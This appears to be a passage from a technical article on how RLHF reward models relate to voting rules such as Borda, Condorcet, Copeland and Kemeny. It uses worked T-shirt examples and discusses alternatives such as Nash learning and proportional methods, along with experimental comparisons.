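Dividing both sides by K−1 shows that i's average predicted chance of winning equals its Borda score. The average for each answer is therefore right, even if individual predictions are wrong.

If answer i has a higher reward than answer k, the model gives i a better chance than k of beating each of the other answers, and a better than even chance of beating k. So i has a higher predicted average and therefore a higher Borda score.

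Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, although he assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true.

We can fit rewards to the T-shirt table as if the four designs were answers. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set the reward of c to 0. The other columns give the model's predictions:

| | Reward | against b | against c | against d | against e | Average |
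|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b** | 1.20 | – | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| **c** | 0 | 0.23 | – | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| **d** | −0.50 | 0.15 | 0.38 | – | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| **e** | −0.74 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.44 | – | 0.30 |

The averages equal the true Borda scores, so b has the highest reward. But the model predicts that b beats c 77 per cent of the time, although customers choose b over c only 49 per cent of the time. More data would not correct this, because no set of four rewards fits all six pairs.

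If one answer wins every comparison it is in, there is no best fit, because the fit keeps improving as that answer's reward grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards. The Borda score of i then equals the average win probability the model predicts for it plus a positive constant times r(i). Both terms rise with r(i), so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

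### What if some pairs appear more often?

Uneven data can change which answer has the highest reward. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, show this with the majority cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with probability 2/3. If all three pairs appear equally often, the rewards are equal. If one pair is missing, the result depends on which one:

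- Without x against z, x has the highest reward.
- Without x against y, y has the highest reward.
- Without y against z, z has the highest reward.

If the training data never compare x with z, the model estimates their relative strength from the other two pairs. Each pair gives odds of 2 to 1, so the model predicts that x beats z with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent of the time. In fact, x would win only a third of these comparisons.

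In the T-shirt example, extra duels between b and c help the Condorcet winner, c, but very slowly. If the other five pairs are equally common, c gets a higher reward than b only when duels between b and c are more than 49 times as common as duels in each other pair.

Halpern and colleagues show that when both answers in each pair come from the same source, the rewards follow the weighted Borda score, which weights each opposing answer by how often the source produces it.

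### One label for each pair

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote of the annotators on each pair and train only on the winner. This turns every probability above 1/2 into 1. In the T-shirt table, c now wins three duels, b two, d one and e none, so c has the highest reward.

The Borda theorem still applies, but to the rounded table, where an option's Borda score is its number of majority wins divided by K−1. The reward model therefore now gives the highest reward to the Copeland winner, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

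This also helps explain a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that seems to contradict the theorem. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, RLHF is Condorcet-consistent when a single person labels each pair. An answer's observed share of wins in each pair is then either 0 or 1. An answer that wins all its labelled comparisons has the most wins, so it is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner of the observed data.

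The design that wins the most comparisons in a sample may not be the Condorcet winner of the population. If a different customer judges each of the six T-shirt pairs once, c, the Condorcet winner, wins all three of its duels only 13 per cent of the time. Design b wins all of its duels 49 per cent of the time, and in the other 38 per cent at least two designs tie for the most wins.

A reward model for a chatbot also learns from many prompts at once. Even with one label per pair, a network that treats similar pairs alike will tend to average their labels, so it again fits shares between 0 and 1. Collecting one label per pair therefore probably doesn't guarantee that a real reward model favours the Condorcet winner.

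### When the model can't give every answer its own reward

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes rewards from features of the text. Changing the reward of one answer therefore changes the rewards of others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They consider two requirements:

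- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should have the higher reward.
- **Majority consistency:** if some weighted sum orders the answers as the majority does in every pair, the fitted reward should give that order.

They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses can violate both majority consistency and unanimity. The Borda count already violates majority consistency, as in the T-shirt example, but it never violates unanimity, so the unanimity failure comes from restricting the rewards.

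Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with a single annotator and three answers. The numbers here follow their example. The annotator gives weights of 0.5 and 1 to two features, while the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1:

| Answer | Features | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
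| y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| z | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers z to y, but the model gives z a lower reward than y. Two of the three comparisons involve x, which differs from y and z mainly in the first feature, so the best fit gives that feature a weight of 0.998 and the second a weight of only 0.055.

Real training doesn't usually fix the size of the weights like this, but disagreement between annotators can have a similar effect. If some people prefer i to j and others prefer j to i, a large difference in reward fits one group very badly. Minimising the loss therefore keeps such differences small, which limits the size of the weights.

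More flexible formulas don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. The proofs use specially constructed data sets, so they don't show how often a large reward model violates unanimity. They also prove that a weighted sum satisfies unanimity in an idealised case where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly over all directions, but majority consistency can fail even in that case.

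Dong and colleagues find that richer features reduce one kind of error but can add another. With few features, the model can't distinguish some answers. With more features it can, but the preferences it has to fit may then contain a majority cycle, which a single number per answer can't represent. They measured both errors on three real data sets, Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

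### What the penalty does to the final choice

The language model doesn't simply give the answer with the highest reward. With ideal training, Halpern and colleagues explain, the share of answer i in its output is proportional to

(share in the starting model) × exp(t r(i)),

where t is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting model is weaker. Borda scores therefore decide which answers gain most relative to their starting shares, but not which answer is most common at the end.

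Suppose the starting model produces c 70 per cent of the time and b, d and e 10 per cent each, and the rewards are those from the T-shirt fit. With t = 1, the trained model still produces c most often, 61 per cent of the time, and b 29 per cent. b overtakes c when t reaches about 1.6, and at t = 3 the model produces b 83 per cent of the time and c 16 per cent. A language model may therefore often produce the Condorcet winner only because its starting model already favoured it and the penalty in training was strong.

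Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO solves an equivalent problem, so skipping the reward model doesn't change which winner the training favours.

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward with a model that predicts which of two answers people would choose, which can represent cycles in preferences. The goal of training is a language model that no other model beats more than half the time. The paper's main algorithm trains the current model against a mixture of itself and the starting model.

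Without a penalty, the result for a single prompt is the von Neumann winner. In the T-shirt contest this is always c, and when there is no Condorcet winner it is a mixture of answers.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for this target with an example. Three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue, the same split as in the earlier example with a, b and c. RLHF therefore favours red, although a majority likes blue best. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but Maskin's argument about strength of preference applies too.

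Nash learning normally also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which matters a lot when the Condorcet winner wins narrowly. Suppose the starting model gives each T-shirt design a quarter of the time. With a penalty of strength τ = 0.1, the trained model gives b 52 per cent of the time and c only 43. With τ = 0.01, it gives c 73 per cent of the time and b 27. Anyone who chooses Nash learning to get the Condorcet winner therefore has to check that the penalty is weak enough.

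Pásztor and colleagues propose a version in which two players take turns. A leader gives an answer, then a follower sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer. Without a penalty, the leader's best choice is the answer whose worst result against any rival is least bad. This is the Condorcet winner if there is one, and in a cycle it is usually still a single answer instead of a lottery. The follower then offers an alternative to a user who doesn't like the first answer.

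### Giving each group its share

If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, RLHF and Nash learning both always give that answer when there is no penalty, ignoring the other 49 per cent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead want the chance of giving an answer to reflect the share of people who like it best.

Comparisons alone don't determine these shares, but they set an upper limit on each. Anyone whose favourite is i chooses it in every duel, so the share of people who like i best can't exceed i's lowest chance of beating any rival. Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to this limit. In the T-shirt contest, the limits are 0.49 for b, 0.51 for c and 0 for d and e. The method prints b 49 per cent of the time and c 51 per cent, which matches the hundred customers' first choices exactly. With more than two serious contenders,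 the match is usually approximate.

This target conflicts with choosing the Condorcet winner, which would give the other 49 customers nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that gradually shifts their method from proportional shares to always picking the Condorcet winner when there is one.

### Losses built for other voting rules

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) keeps the single reward but changes the loss. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. The paper's "soft Kemeny" loss levels off, so it roughly counts the human choices that the reward order contradicts. The authors prove that, as the smoothing vanishes, the reward order approaches the one with the fewest contradictions among those the model can represent. If the model can represent every order, that order ranks the Condorcet winner first.

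In the T-shirt contest, though, moving c above b lowers the share of contradicted choices between them only from 51 to 49 per cent. Training could easily miss such a small improvement if the data is imperfect or there is too much smoothing.

The "soft Copeland" loss is meant to ignore the size of each win, but the proof that it favours the majority's choice covers only one pair at a time. When summed over several pairs, the loss still weights each pair by its margin. With very little smoothing and only a tiny penalty on large rewards, it therefore approaches the Kemeny rule, not Copeland's. The two rules can differ when there is no Condorcet winner.

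An and colleagues tested the losses only on artificial preferences, among five, seven or nine options. The Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Condorcet winner, while the soft Kemeny loss always found it.

### Tests on real preference data

The experiments that come closest to comparing the two targets on real preferences don't ask people to judge the results. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens data set. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and used them to train each method. They then calculated how often people would prefer the recommended film to one drawn at random:

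| Method | Preferred to a random film | Average gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0.061 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0.012 |

The first measure is essentially the Borda score, so it favours RLHF by design. Kim and colleagues' own method also reached 77.8 per cent at its most extreme setting, where it picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The Borda winner and the Condorcet winner may therefore have been the same film. If so, this experiment gives little evidence about what happens when they differ.

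The last column shows how much a group with the same favourite film could raise that film's chance of being recommended by lying about its preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues had warned that the link with the Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. The T-shirt customers who support c have the same reason. If all 51 pretend to like b least, with 41 ranking c, d, e, b and 10 ranking c, e, d, b, the Borda totals become 153 for c, 150 each for d and e, and 147 for b, so c wins. If the target is the Condorcet winner, these customers have no reason to lie, because c already wins.

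Pásztor and colleagues fitted a preference model to HelpSteer2, a data set of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 1,000 steps with each method. The preference model favoured Nash learning over RLHF in 60.7 per cent of comparisons. Against the untrained model, Nash learning scored 72.1 per cent and RLHF 59.3 per cent. The leader in the turn-taking method did about as well as Nash learning, and the follower beat Nash learning 59.4 per cent of the time.

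This measure is closer to what Nash learning optimises, just as the film measure was closer to what RLHF optimises. The algorithms also differ in more than their target, so part of the gap may come from how well each one trained. A more direct test would be to find prompts on which the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner differ, and ask new users which answer serves them better.
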